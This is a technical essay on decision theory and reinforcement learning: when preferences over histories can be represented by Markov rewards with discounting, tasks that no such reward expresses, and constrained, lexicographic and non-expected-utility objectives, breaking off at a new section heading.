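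Qin and Shubik call the connection "normatively attractive" but suspect that it fails empirically, though they report no data. If an experiment found that the scales differ, its participants could still satisfy all of Herstein and Milnor's axioms and all of Shapley's.

### Comparing one person with another

Suppose Maria and Tom each have a week in Greece, and we can give one of them a second week. If we set each person's utility at 0 for staying at home and 1 for two weeks in Greece, the extra week raises Maria's utility from 0.7 to 1 and Tom's from 0.8 to 1. Maria then gains 0.3 and Tom gains 0.2. But we can multiply all of Tom's utilities by 10 and still represent the same preferences, and then he gains 2. Since each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit, we can't determine from their preferences who gains more.

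One common convention assigns 0 to each person's worst alternative and 1 to each person's best. This assumes that the difference between best and worst matters equally to everyone, which is doubtful if Tom hardly cares about holidays. Shapley's axioms don't help either, because they only cover comparisons between improvements for the same person.

How much we need to assume depends on the comparison. To rank outcomes by total utility for a fixed group of people, we need a common unit but not a common zero, since adding 5 to all of Tom's utilities adds 5 to every total and leaves the ranking unchanged. To tell whether Maria or Tom is better off, we also need a common zero. Anyone who adds up people's utilities, or pools their judgements in one reward model, has to decide how much weight to give each person's numbers.

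Bargaining is one possible source of a common unit. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley accepts an outcome as the value of a game only if one can rescale the players' utilities so that the outcome both maximizes their total and shares it fairly. But the rescaling depends on what each player could gain in that game, so it may reflect bargaining power more than need.

Even if Maria and Tom agreed on every question about which of them gets more utility from something, their agreement would not show that their utilities are comparable. Narens and Luce (1983) model people who answer such questions by using their own idea of the other person's utility function, and show that such people can come to agree completely even if their utilities are not comparable.

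## From utilities of whole histories to rewards for single steps

If someone's ranking of lotteries over histories satisfies Herstein and Milnor's three axioms, each history has a utility, and a policy is worth the average utility of the histories it might produce.

The theorem treats a history as a single object. None of the axioms refers to steps, or to the fact that two histories can be identical until their last step. Suppose an agent can receive ten observations and take four actions, which gives 40 possible steps. There are then 40¹⁰ histories of ten steps, about ten quadrillion, and the axioms allow any pattern of utilities across them. A Markov reward for the same agent has only 40 numbers, one for each possible step.

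Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) illustrate this freedom with a small example in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. In a version of their example, a traveller reaches Lyon by train or by car and then sleeps in a hotel or a tent. The traveller may prefer the hotel after a train journey and the tent after a drive, so an agent acting for this traveller has to remember how it got to Lyon.

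### The split that always works

We can choose the zero of the utility scale, so let the empty history, written ε, have a utility of 0. Write h·t for the history h followed by the step t. Bowling and colleagues point out that the following rule turns any utility into rewards:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

The reward for a step is the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far. Over a history of three steps x, y and z, the rewards are u(x) − 0, u(xy) − u(x) and u(xyz) − u(xy). All the terms in their sum cancel except u(xyz), so the return equals the utility of the whole history.

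So the reward hypothesis is true of anyone who satisfies the axioms, if rewards may depend on the entire past. But we have only rewritten the utilities as rewards. To calculate the reward for the thousandth step, we need the utilities of two long histories, and the agent and an outside observer may both lack the memory to work them out. Most learning algorithms need a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Such a reward exists only if the preferences satisfy at least one more axiom.

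### Memorylessness and additivity

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add an axiom that they call memorylessness. Write t·A for the lottery that starts with the step t and continues with the lottery A. For every step t and all lotteries A and B that can follow it,

t·A ≽ t·B exactly when A ≽ B

In other words, what has already happened doesn't change the ranking of what could come next. The traveller in Lyon violates this. For anyone who satisfies it along with the usual axioms, there are numbers r(t) and m(t), with m(t) above 0, such that

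u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h)

The proof uses the fact that linear utilities for the same preferences differ only by a positive affine transformation. For a fixed step t, the function that assigns u(t·A) to each lottery A is linear, because putting t in front of a mixture is the same as putting it in front of both parts. By memorylessness, this function also ranks the lotteries that can follow t in the same order as u does. So u(t·A) = r(t) + m(t)u(A), where r(t) and m(t) depend only on t. If A is the empty history, then r(t) = u(t).

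The 40-step agent now needs 80 numbers instead of quadrillions. It can also choose its actions without considering earlier steps. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that if the current state contains everything needed to predict the future, and every policy has a well-defined value, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal.

The multiplier m(t) allows preferences that no sum of rewards can represent. Suppose a diner gives soup a utility of 1, pâté 2, fish 6 and steak 10, when each is the whole meal. The pâté is so rich that it has a multiplier of 0.2, while the soup has a multiplier of 1. The two-course meals then have these utilities:

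| Starter | Followed by fish | Followed by steak |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | 7 | 11 |
| Pâté | 3.2 | 4 |

The diner prefers steak to fish after either soup or pâté, as memorylessness requires. Pâté is also the better starter, but pâté followed by steak makes a worse meal than soup followed by fish.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh get a plain sum of rewards by strengthening memorylessness to an axiom they call additivity. Suppose two gambles each have an equally probable branch that begins with the same past. Under additivity, replacing that past with another in both gambles doesn't change their ranking, even if their other branches differ.

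It takes only one replacement to show that the multiplier must be 1. An even chance of h or nothing is obviously as good as an even chance of nothing or h. Now put t in front of the first branch of each gamble. By additivity, an even chance of t·h or nothing must be as good as an even chance of t or h. In utilities,

½(r(t) + m(t)u(h)) = ½r(t) + ½u(h)

so m(t) = 1 whenever u(h) isn't 0. The diner fails this test. An even chance of pâté and steak together or nothing is worth 2, while an even chance of pâté alone or steak alone is worth 6.

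Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reconcile a plain sum of rewards with discounting by treating the discount as part of the environment. If an episode has a 10% chance of ending after each step, a reward of 1 per step has an expected total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, which is also the discounted return when γ = 0.9. The discount then describes how long the episode is expected to last rather than the agent's preferences.

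The strongest axiom says that only the first and last states of a history affect its utility, which is therefore φ(last state) − φ(first state) for some function φ. This suits chess, where only the result matters, but not gymnastics, where the judges score the whole routine.

### Discounts that vary from step to step

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already derived a reward and a multiplier by a different route. Pitis ranks "prospects", each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from it, rather than histories, which show only what happened. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody has the same history whether or not a crash was likely, and it is unclear whether we should judge the decision or the outcome.

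Pitis assumes that preferences over prospects don't depend on the time or on earlier events, and adds three axioms to the textbook ones:

- **Irrelevance of unrealizable actions:** two policies that produce the same behaviour from a state are equally good there, even if they would act differently in situations that never arise.
- **Dynamic consistency:** the ranking of plans for later steps is the same just before the agent takes an action and just after, before it sees the result.
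- **Horizon continuity:** following a policy for n steps and then switching to another has a utility that approaches the first policy's utility as n grows.

The utility of taking action a in state s and then following a policy is R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) times the expected utility of following that policy from the next state. The proof again compares two linear utilities for the same preferences. Γ acts as the discount factor, but it can vary with the state and action.

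A cliff example shows why a fixed discount isn't enough. Someone walks forever along one of three parallel paths on a cliff, and can jump down one level at a time but never climb back. Pitis gives staying on the high path a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Suppose also that, from the middle path, jumping at once has a utility of 80 and jumping one step later has a utility of 70. From the high path, jumping down twice without delay has a utility of 70, and waiting one step before doing so has a utility of 60.

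With γ = 0.9, one step of waiting on the middle path must have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so waiting forever has a return of −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. On the high path, a step of waiting must have a reward of 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, so waiting forever has a return of −30. The middle path comes out 10 ahead, although the walker values it 50 less than the high path. No other fixed discount helps, because the difference is 10 for every γ.

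Giving each path its own discount makes it possible to match all these utilities. If waiting on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of ½, then waiting one step gives 25 + ½ × 70 = 60, and waiting forever gives 25 + ½ × 50 = 50. On the middle path, a reward of 0 and a discount of ⅞ give 70 for waiting one step and 0 for waiting forever.

The fixed-discount rewards still rank the best policy first, since jumping at once beats waiting. Pitis proves that for any fixed γ below 1, there is a reward that gives the correct best policy and the correct values for it, though it may rank worse policies incorrectly. Such a reward is enough for an agent that finds the best policy, but not always for one that only gets close, because that agent may have to choose between two imperfect policies.

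Pitis also allows Γ to exceed 1 for some steps. The economists Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein had ruled this out by assuming that the utilities of all possible histories stay within some limit. If a step has no reward of its own but doubles the value of everything after it, repeating it before a history worth 1 gives histories worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, which eventually exceed any limit. Pitis replies that some steps can't be repeated. A chess player can't keep repeating the same opening pawn move, so there is no reason to assign a value to that sequence.

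Prospects have the drawback that nobody chooses among all of them, since an agent in one state can only choose between policies that start there. To compare prospects that start in different states, Pitis imagines a designer who chooses before knowing which state the agent will be in, and concedes that such preferences are hard to observe. Lotteries over histories are easier to offer to someone.

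### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues return to histories. They make no assumption that the environment is Markov, and their extra axiom includes the discount explicitly. To derive it, we express unequal differences between utilities as an indifference between gambles, as we did earlier for equal differences. Suppose A is better than B by α times as much as C is better than D:

u(A) − u(B) = α(u(C) − u(D))

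Moving the negative terms to the other side gives u(A) + αu(D) = u(B) + αu(C). Dividing both sides by 1 + α makes the weights on each side add up to 1, so each side is the expected utility of a gamble. With λ = 1/(1 + α), the equation means that AλD ~ BλC.

Now compare two lotteries that start with the step t. If t shrinks the difference between A and B by a factor of γ(t), then u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)). Expressing this as an indifference gives the axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. For all lotteries A and B and every step t,

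(t·A)λB ~ (t·B)λA, where λ = 1/(1 + γ(t))

Here γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and has to be the same for every A and B. If γ(t) = 1, each gamble is a fair coin toss between two histories. Suppose one history is wonderful and the other is dull, and one of them must begin with an extra step t. Under the axiom, the agent doesn't care which one.

The main theorem says that preferences satisfy the textbook axioms and temporal γ-indifference exactly when there is a linear utility u with u(ε) = 0, and a Markov reward r, such that

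u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

To prove that the axioms imply this rule, let A be the history h and B the empty history. The axiom says that (t·h)λε ~ tλh, and multiplying the two expected utilities by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Since u(ε) is 0, we get the rule by defining r(t) as u(t). Applying the rule repeatedly to a history xyz gives r(x) + γ(x)r(y) + γ(x)γ(y)r(z). This is a discounted return in which each step sets the discount for the steps after it.

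For the converse, averaging the rule over the histories in a lottery shows that it holds for lotteries too. So u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) and u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B) both equal r(t), and rearranging this equality gives the axiom. Bowling and colleagues have also formalized the theorem in Lean 4.

Different discounts produce the usual types of task. A discount of 0.9 at every step gives ordinary discounting, 1 gives a plain sum, and 0 ends an episode because nothing afterwards counts. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom to fixed-discount tasks by requiring the same factor at every step.

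Apart from the case where γ(t) = 0, temporal γ-indifference adds to memorylessness only the requirement that γ(t) be at most 1. Bowling and colleagues state that the two are equivalent, given the other axioms, if γ(t) can be any number from 0 upwards. Their proof assumes that γ(t) is above 0, which is necessary because all continuations are equally good after a step with γ(t) = 0, whereas memorylessness requires the agent to keep preferring the better one. If γ(t) is 1 for every step, temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to additivity.

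| Source | What the person ranks | Extra assumptions | Value of a step t followed by h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Lotteries over states paired with policies | Three axioms, plus no dependence on the past | Reward plus a positive multiple of the expected utility of what follows |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries over finite histories | Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
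| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries over finite histories | Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| Bowling and colleagues | Lotteries over finite histories | Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |

Finite histories leave open how to compare policies that run forever. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works with infinite histories instead, noting that they can model finite ones but not the other way round. Bowling and colleagues prefer one policy to another if, from some number of steps onwards, its lottery over histories is always at least as good. This rule can't rank some pairs of policies. For example, if one policy has rewards of 1, −2, 2, −2, 2 and so on, its undiscounted total alternates between 1 and −1, so it is repeatedly better and then worse than a policy that always gets 0. The ranking of policies can therefore be incomplete even when the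 ranking of lotteries is complete.

### Testing for a Markov reward

We can check the extra axiom with a few gambles. Suppose there are two possible steps, x and y. A person finds x exactly as good as an even chance of y or nothing (ε), and finds x followed by y exactly as good as y alone. If we set u(ε) = 0 and u(y) = 2, then u(x) = 1 and u(xy) = 2.

If a Markov reward exists, r(x) = 1 and r(y) = 2. The history xy then requires 2 = 1 + γ(x) × 2, so γ(x) = ½. This determines the utility of doing x twice:

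u(xx) = 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5

The person should therefore find xx exactly as good as a 75% chance of y and a 25% chance of nothing. Suppose they are instead indifferent when the chance of y is 90%, so u(xx) = 1.8. No Markov reward fits these answers, because a discount of 0.8 would account for xx but would give xy a utility of 2.6 instead of 2. The answers don't violate Herstein and Milnor's axioms, so a utility over histories may well exist.

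Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that constructs the reward. It sorts the single steps and the histories that repeat a step twice, places them on one scale by searching for break-even gambles, and calculates

γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1

For the 40-step agent, the formula requires the utilities of only 80 histories and the empty one. But it assumes that the preferences satisfy the axioms. If we applied it to the person above, we would get γ(x) = 0.8 and the wrong utility for xy, with nothing to indicate the error. The formula also fails when u(t) is 0. We can then use any history h with a non-zero utility, since γ(t) = (u(t·h) − u(t))/u(h).

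More detailed observations can make a Markov reward work. If the agent can tell that the previous step was x, then x after x counts as a separate step with its own reward. A reward of 1.6 for it gives 1 + ½ × 1.6 = 1.8, as required. If a designer who keeps a log provides the reward, the agent doesn't need to be able to tell the two steps apart. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by applying the axioms to the designer's observations. Taken far enough, though, this method gives every history its own observation and the reward becomes r(t; h) again, so in practice it matters how much memory the preferences require.

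### The zero point of a reward

We can choose both the zero and the unit of a linear utility, but only the unit of a Markov reward, because setting u(ε) = 0 already fixed the zero. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes the unit and leaves the preferences unchanged.

That is why adding 2 to every reward could change the cleaning robot's best choice. For example, one history might have two steps with a reward of 1 each, and another a single step with a reward of 3. Without discounting, the single-step history is ahead by 3 to 2. Adding 2 to the utility of each history keeps it ahead by 5 to 4, but adding 2 to the reward for each step puts it behind by 5 to 6. Discounting doesn't prevent such reversals. With γ = 0.9, the single-step history is ahead by 3 to 1.9 before 2 is added to each reward and behind by 5 to 5.7 afterward.

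To see which change to the rewards matches a change of utility, let v = u + b. Then

v(t·h) = r(t) + (1 − γ(t))b + γ(t)v(h)

So adding b to every utility is equivalent to adding (1 − γ(t))b to the reward for each step and b when the history ends. Without discounting, the rewards for steps don't change, and all of b is added at the end.

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how an agent ranks histories if all the histories it can choose between have the same number of steps. In a game that always lasts three turns, for example, adding 2 per turn adds 6 to every undiscounted return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, explain that the ranking can change when histories from the same state can differ in length. The ranking also stays the same for an agent that runs forever with a fixed discount. *Relative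 Value Learning* (2026) proves that adding (1 − γ)c to every reward raises the value of every state by exactly c, so with γ = 0.9, adding 2 per step adds 20 to the value of every state.

If the discount varies between steps, adding the same constant to every reward can change which option is better, even when the process never ends. Suppose an agent must choose between two steps to repeat forever. The first has a reward of 3 and a discount of 0.5, so its return is 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6. The second has a reward of 0.5 and a discount of 0.9, so its return is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Adding 1 to both rewards changes the returns to 8 and 15, which makes the second option better.

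We can also make the shift harmless by padding short histories. If an idle step with a reward of 0 follows the single step with a reward of 3, then after adding 2 to each step, the padded history totals 7 and the other totals 6.

When histories can differ in length, the zero of a reward is meaningful, unlike the zero of a utility. A step has a reward of 0 if taking it and stopping is exactly as good as not starting. Ratios of rewards are meaningful too. In the example with x and y, the reward for y is twice the reward for x because x is as good as an even chance of y or nothing. If every available history has the same length, the agent never chooses between acting and stopping, so we can't tell from its choices where the zero lies.

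### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

The theorems above start with preferences over outcomes. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) instead let a designer specify a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories of a fixed length. The rankings may be partial. They treat the discount as part of the environment and say that a reward expresses a task if the values it produces match the specification. They prove that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward expresses.

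Two counterexamples use only two states and two actions. In one, the designer accepts only the policy that takes the second action in the left state and the first action in the right state. But an agent that takes the second action in the left state never reaches the right state. A policy that differs only in the right state therefore produces the same behavior and has the same value from the start, so no reward can make it worse than the accepted policy.

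In the other, the designer accepts the two policies that take different actions in the two states and rejects the two that take the same action in both. Suppose the agent visits the states in turn whatever it does. A policy's value is then the sum of a number for its action in the first state, f₁ or f₂, and a number for its action in the second, g₁ or g₂. The acceptable policies have values f₁ + g₂ and f₂ + g₁, and the others have f₁ + g₁ and f₂ + g₂. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both be better than the other two.

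A more natural task has the same structure. A designer wants a robot on a grid to keep moving in one direction and doesn't mind which. If the robot observes only its position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the rest.

Bowling and colleagues classify the two counterexamples differently. The first breaks their assumption that a person judges policies by the lotteries over histories they produce. Since the two policies produce identical histories, a preference between them isn't a preference about outcomes. Pitis's first extra axiom excludes it for the same reason. The second counterexample violates temporal γ-indifference, which implies that the ranking of what comes next can't reverse depending on what came before. The designer wants the second action after the first, but the first after the second. As with xx, the remedy is to let the agent observe its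 previous action, so that a Markov reward can favor switching.

The first counterexample seems less worrying than the second, because the agent does what the designer wants however we resolve it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a reward of 1 for each action that matches a desired policy, and −1 for any other, always makes that policy optimal. This reward fails in the first counterexample only because the designer also requires the policy to beat another that behaves identically.

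Abel and colleagues also show how to find a reward when one exists. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the policy's expected discounted number of visits to a state. The environment determines these weights, so requiring one policy to be better than another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A set of acceptable policies needs to be compared only with the policies that differ from one of them in a single action. A standard solver then returns suitable rewards, or the result that none exist, in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

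They used this algorithm to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and sets of less similar policies were less likely to have one. Random sets may not resemble the tasks engineers care about, but the experiment shows that the failures aren't confined to specially constructed cases.

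A task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them, which is a problem for designers who don't know where the agent will operate. Preferences that satisfy Bowling and colleagues' axioms avoid this problem because the axioms concern histories and don't refer to the environment. However, a person must then rank every sequence of steps, including sequences that no real environment would produce, and Pitis's point about impossible chess games applies here too.

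A Markov reward is only one way to specify an objective. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 formalisms in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* and find none that is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimize. Some of the alternatives to Markov rewards suit goals with constraints, strict priorities or attitudes to risk. Such goals can violate the axioms in different ways.

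### Memory and meaning

Researchers later studied how much of the past an agent needs to remember. Pitis (2019) suggested merging two histories if they end in the same state and lead to the same ranking of future policies, and treating each merged group as a state. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, develops a similar idea for tasks with a fixed final date. Two histories merge if they end in the same physical state, if each plan for the future is as good after one as after the other, and if both conditions still hold after any identical next step. A robot that gets a bonus the first time it enters each room would need to remember which rooms it has visited, but not when or in what order.

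Haskell proves that, under certain conditions, this is the smallest memory that allows step-by-step evaluation of the preferences. The evaluation needn't be a sum of rewards, because Haskell uses more general rules to combine present and future and doesn't assume independence. So we know from this result what an agent must remember, but we still need the other axioms to get a reward.

Two other extensions keep the reward but change the setting. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) gives conditions under which people compare fragments of behaviour by adding the rewards within each fragment to the value of the situation in which it ends. In the 2026 work on entropy bonuses, Pitis again derives a reward and a variable discount from the textbook axioms and dynamic consistency, then extends the result to agents that choose their actions at random.

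Abel and Ho (September 2026) conclude more generally that rewards are like the words and grammar of a language, and preferences are like the meanings of its sentences. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. Similarly, two reward functions mean the same thing if they lead to the same preferences. Adding 2 to every reward preserves preferences in a game that always lasts three turns but changes them in a race to a charger.

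They also stress that a list of rewards has no meaning until we say how to combine them. The rewards 2, −1, 0 and 4 add up to 5 without discounting but only to about 4.0 when γ = 0.9, and a different rule might count only the largest. Bowling and colleagues' theorem connects one such rule to the preferences it can express. (Abel and Ho restate the 2021 result too strongly when they say that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. With one state and two actions, we can reward either action more highly, or both equally, and that covers every possible set.)

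Abel and Ho ask what a reward of 7 means. It has meaning only relative to other rewards, since we can choose the unit. If another step has a reward of 1, and the rewards represent preferences in Bowling and colleagues' sense, then taking that step and stopping is exactly as good as a one-in-seven chance of the step worth 7 and otherwise nothing. An engineer who assigns rewards of 1 and 7 to two steps commits the agent to this comparison, even if the engineer would disagree with it.

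## Preferences that break an axiom and what can represent them

An engineer who disagrees with the comparison behind rewards of 1 and 7 can change the numbers. But no linear utility can represent preferences that violate one of Herstein and Milnor's axioms. Independence, continuity and completeness each have serious critics. Someone who drops one of these axioms can often still represent their preferences with numbers, but the kind of representation depends on which axiom they drop.

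### Allais's two choices

Allais asked people to imagine two choices. The first is between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million, with nothing otherwise. Allais thought it reasonable to choose the certain 100 million in the first and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second.

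No linear utility fits both answers. If we set the utility of nothing at 0, taking the certain 100 million means that

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100)

Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides gives 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500). But taking the 10% chance of 500 million means that 0.10u(500) > 0.11u(100).

Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, set out Allais's two reasons. The first is the value of certainty, since a sure 100 million is already a fortune and a person may not want to run even a 1% risk of losing it. When neither option is certain and the chances of getting nothing are 89% and 90%, the larger prize matters more. The second reason is that the same 1% chance of getting nothing affects people differently in the two choices. In the three-way gamble it is the only chance of getting nothing, whereas in the other choice it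 adds to an 89% chance the person already faces. So how much one branch of a lottery matters depends on the other branches, which independence rules out.

Savage treated the pair of answers as a mistake that people should correct. His reply pictures the lotteries as draws from an urn of 100 numbered balls, with prizes in millions:

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
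| Certain 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Three-way gamble | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| 11% chance of 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% chance of 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

If one of the last 89 balls comes up, the person's decision doesn't affect the prize in either choice. If one of the first 11 comes up, the two choices offer the same prizes. The person should therefore decide the same way in both. This argument presents independence vividly, but it doesn't address Allais's second reason, that the prize in the last column affects how the person feels about the prizes in the others.

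Some defenders of expected utility accept Allais's answers and redescribe the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a certain fortune brings regret or disappointment, so they count it as a different outcome from merely getting nothing. Ball 11 then no longer gives the same result in both choices, and the answers don't violate independence.

Mongin and Baccelli reject this move because it makes Allais's answers consistent with the theory without explaining them. It also counts disappointment in only one place, although someone who wins 100 million might be disappointed at missing 500 million. Finally, they imagine the draw in two stages. The person first learns whether one of the first 11 balls has come up and, if so, plays a gamble with a 10/11 chance of 500 million. Anyone who loses that gamble has just missed 500 million, whichever choice they originally faced, so it is odd to record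 disappointment in only one case.

They prefer theories that leave the outcomes alone and change the formula. Economists developed several in the 1980s. In a simple version, the value of a gamble is its expected utility minus ¾ of its expected shortfall, where an outcome's shortfall is how far it falls below the gamble's expected utility. Suppose nothing, 100 million and 500 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2:

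| Option | Expected utility | Expected shortfall | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three-way gamble | 1.01 | 0.019 | 0.996 |
| 11% chance of 100 | 0.11 | 0.098 | 0.037 |
| 10% chance of 500 | 0.12 | 0.108 | 0.039 |

These values match both of Allais's answers. The preferences are still complete and continuous, and every gamble has a number, but the number for a mixture is no longer the average of the numbers for its parts.

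### Refusing free information

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that violating independence has a drawback. He shows that anyone with complete, transitive and continuous preferences that violate independence will sometimes refuse free information, whereas someone who maximizes expected utility never loses by receiving it.

We can see this with Allais's choices. Let G be a 10/11 chance of 500 million. If one of the first 11 balls comes up, every option in the table gives the person either G or 100 million. Suppose the person prefers 100 million to G, and is about to take the 10% chance of 500 million. Someone offers to reveal, before the decision, whether one of the first 11 balls has come up. If it has, the person will choose 100 million over G. Accepting the offer therefore amounts to taking the 11% chance of 100 million, which the person likes less,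 so they refuse.

If the person prefers G to 100 million, the problem arises in the other choice. After learning that one of the first 11 balls has come up, they would choose G, so accepting the information amounts to taking the three-way gamble. They prefer the certain 100 million, so they again refuse the information.

Wakker sets aside ordinary reasons to avoid information, such as fear of bad news, by assuming that the information changes only the probabilities. The argument also assumes that people can foresee what they will choose later and can't prevent it, but not that they approve of it in advance. The assumption that they can't prevent it is the weak point, because someone who could commit to a plan before the draw would have no reason to refuse the information. Allais denied that decisions before and after the draw have to agree, because the whole distribution matters beforehand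 and part of it has disappeared afterwards.

Wakker admits that the argument may look circular, because a defender of independence can always blame a violation on some hidden effect of the information. He suggests reading the argument as a proposal about what a theory of rational choice should require.

### Goals with a constraint

Engineers often want to maximize one expected reward, r₁, while keeping another, r₂, at or above a threshold. For a delivery robot, r₁ might count deliveries and r₂ might be the energy left over from a budget. Suppose three policies have these expected totals:

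| Policy | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximize expected r₁ subject to expected r₂ ≥ 0. A is better than B, because B breaks the constraint. Mixing each equally with C gives expected totals (r₁, r₂) of (0, 0.5) for A½C and (2.5, 0) for B½C. Both mixtures meet the constraint and B½C has the higher r₁, so the order reverses, which violates independence.

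Bowling and colleagues point out that constrained goals can also violate continuity. Here, the mixture of B and C improves as the share of B rises to one half, but any larger share breaks the constraint and suddenly makes the mixture worse than A.

Whether these preferences are reasonable depends on what r₂ measures. If r₂ measures energy and the robot makes many trips on one energy budget, the energy that C saves can offset B's excess. If r₂ measures harm to passers-by, a coin toss between B and C does not protect the people the robot meets when the coin selects B. The constraint holds only on average, so an engineer who wants every run to be safe needs a different one.

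The best mixture here, B½C, is better than A, B or C alone. A linear utility can't represent this because it never assigns a mixture a higher value than its best part. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, note that agents with constrained goals may need to choose actions at random to perform optimally. The best policy that uses only the current state may also depend on where the agent is likely to start.

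People often replace a constraint with a penalty, which combines the two rewards into one, r₁ + kr₂. If k is below 2.5, B alone is best, and if k is above 2.5, C is best. At exactly 2.5, B, C and every mixture of them tie. So the only penalty that makes B½C optimal also makes B optimal, although B breaks the constraint.

Wakker's problem arises here too. Suppose a coin toss either makes the robot follow C or lets it choose between A and B. Before the toss, planning to choose B gives the better lottery, B½C. But once the toss has given the robot the choice, C can no longer compensate for B, so a robot that applies the constraint afresh will switch to A. To follow the better plan, it has to remember that the branch that didn't occur had energy to spare.

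### Strict priorities

Now suppose the designer compares policies by expected r₂ first, and uses r₁ only to break ties. With r₁ listed first as before, let X = (10, 0), Y = (0, 0) and Z = (10, −1). X is better than Y, which is better than Z. A mixture XλZ has an r₂ of λ − 1, which is negative for every λ below 1, so the mixture is worse than Y. At λ = 1 the mixture is X, which is better than Y. No mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y, so continuity fails. (These three policies also show a failure of continuity under the constrained goal.)

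Unlike the constrained goal, this ranking satisfies independence. Mixing two policies with a third in the same proportions shrinks any differences between them but does not reverse or eliminate them, and it leaves ties unchanged.

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that dropping continuity leads to such rankings in general. As Shakerinava and colleagues state the theorem, preferences that are complete, transitive and independent at every weight have a utility that is a list of numbers. A lottery's list is the average of its outcomes' lists, entry by entry. Two lists are compared lexicographically, like words in a dictionary, so the first entry on which they differ decides their order. If one entry is enough, the utility is an ordinary linear one.

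As with a single utility, we can change the zero and unit of each entry in the list without changing the preferences it represents. We can also add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one. In the example, (r₂, r₁) and (r₂, r₁ + 100r₂) represent the same preferences, because the second entry matters only when two policies have equal r₂, and then the extra term adds the same amount to both. So it makes no sense to ask how much r₁ the designer would accept for a unit of r₂.

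Shakerinava and colleagues give the list a finite length, which is correct for finitely many outcomes but not for the infinitely many histories to which they apply the theorem. Suppose an event can happen any number of times in a row. A person compares two lotteries by finding the longest run whose probability differs between them, and prefers the lottery that makes that run more likely. This ranking is complete, transitive, independent and memoryless. But any increase in the probability of a longer run outweighs all differences in the probabilities of shorter ones, so each length needs its own entry and no finite list is enough.

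Their main application avoids this problem because it needs only two entries. They assume that one outcome is so bad that any lottery with any chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. They call this axiom Safety First and assume continuity only among the safe lotteries. The designer must then rank lotteries by the probability of avoiding the bad outcome, and use the expected utility of the safe outcomes only to break ties.

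With memorylessness, this gives a rule for single steps. If a step with reward r comes before a continuation that stays safe with probability s and has a second entry of v, the second entry for the whole is

sr + γv

where the multiplier γ can depend on the step. For example, a robot earns 10 and then faces a 10% chance of disaster, with v = 5 and γ = 1. The total is 0.9 × 10 + 5 = 14. The reward of 10 counts only 90% because a disaster wipes out what the robot earned before it as well as what it could have earned later.

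Strict priority is attractive when the first goal is to prevent a catastrophe, but it lets a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk outweigh any gain on other goals. An agent's risk estimates for two options will rarely be exactly equal, so the second goal might hardly ever affect its choice. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic goals suit only cases in which no trade-off is acceptable, which may be uncommon.

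A large penalty can rank a fixed list of policies in the same order as strict priority. With r₁ + 11r₂, the values of X, Y and Z are 10, 0 and −1, which is the right order. But an equal mixture of X and Z is worth 4.5, so it ranks above Y, though the designer considers it worse. An agent maximizing this reward would accept any chance of Z below 10/11 to get the extra r₁. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers that limit to 1%, and no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

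### Several utilities instead of one

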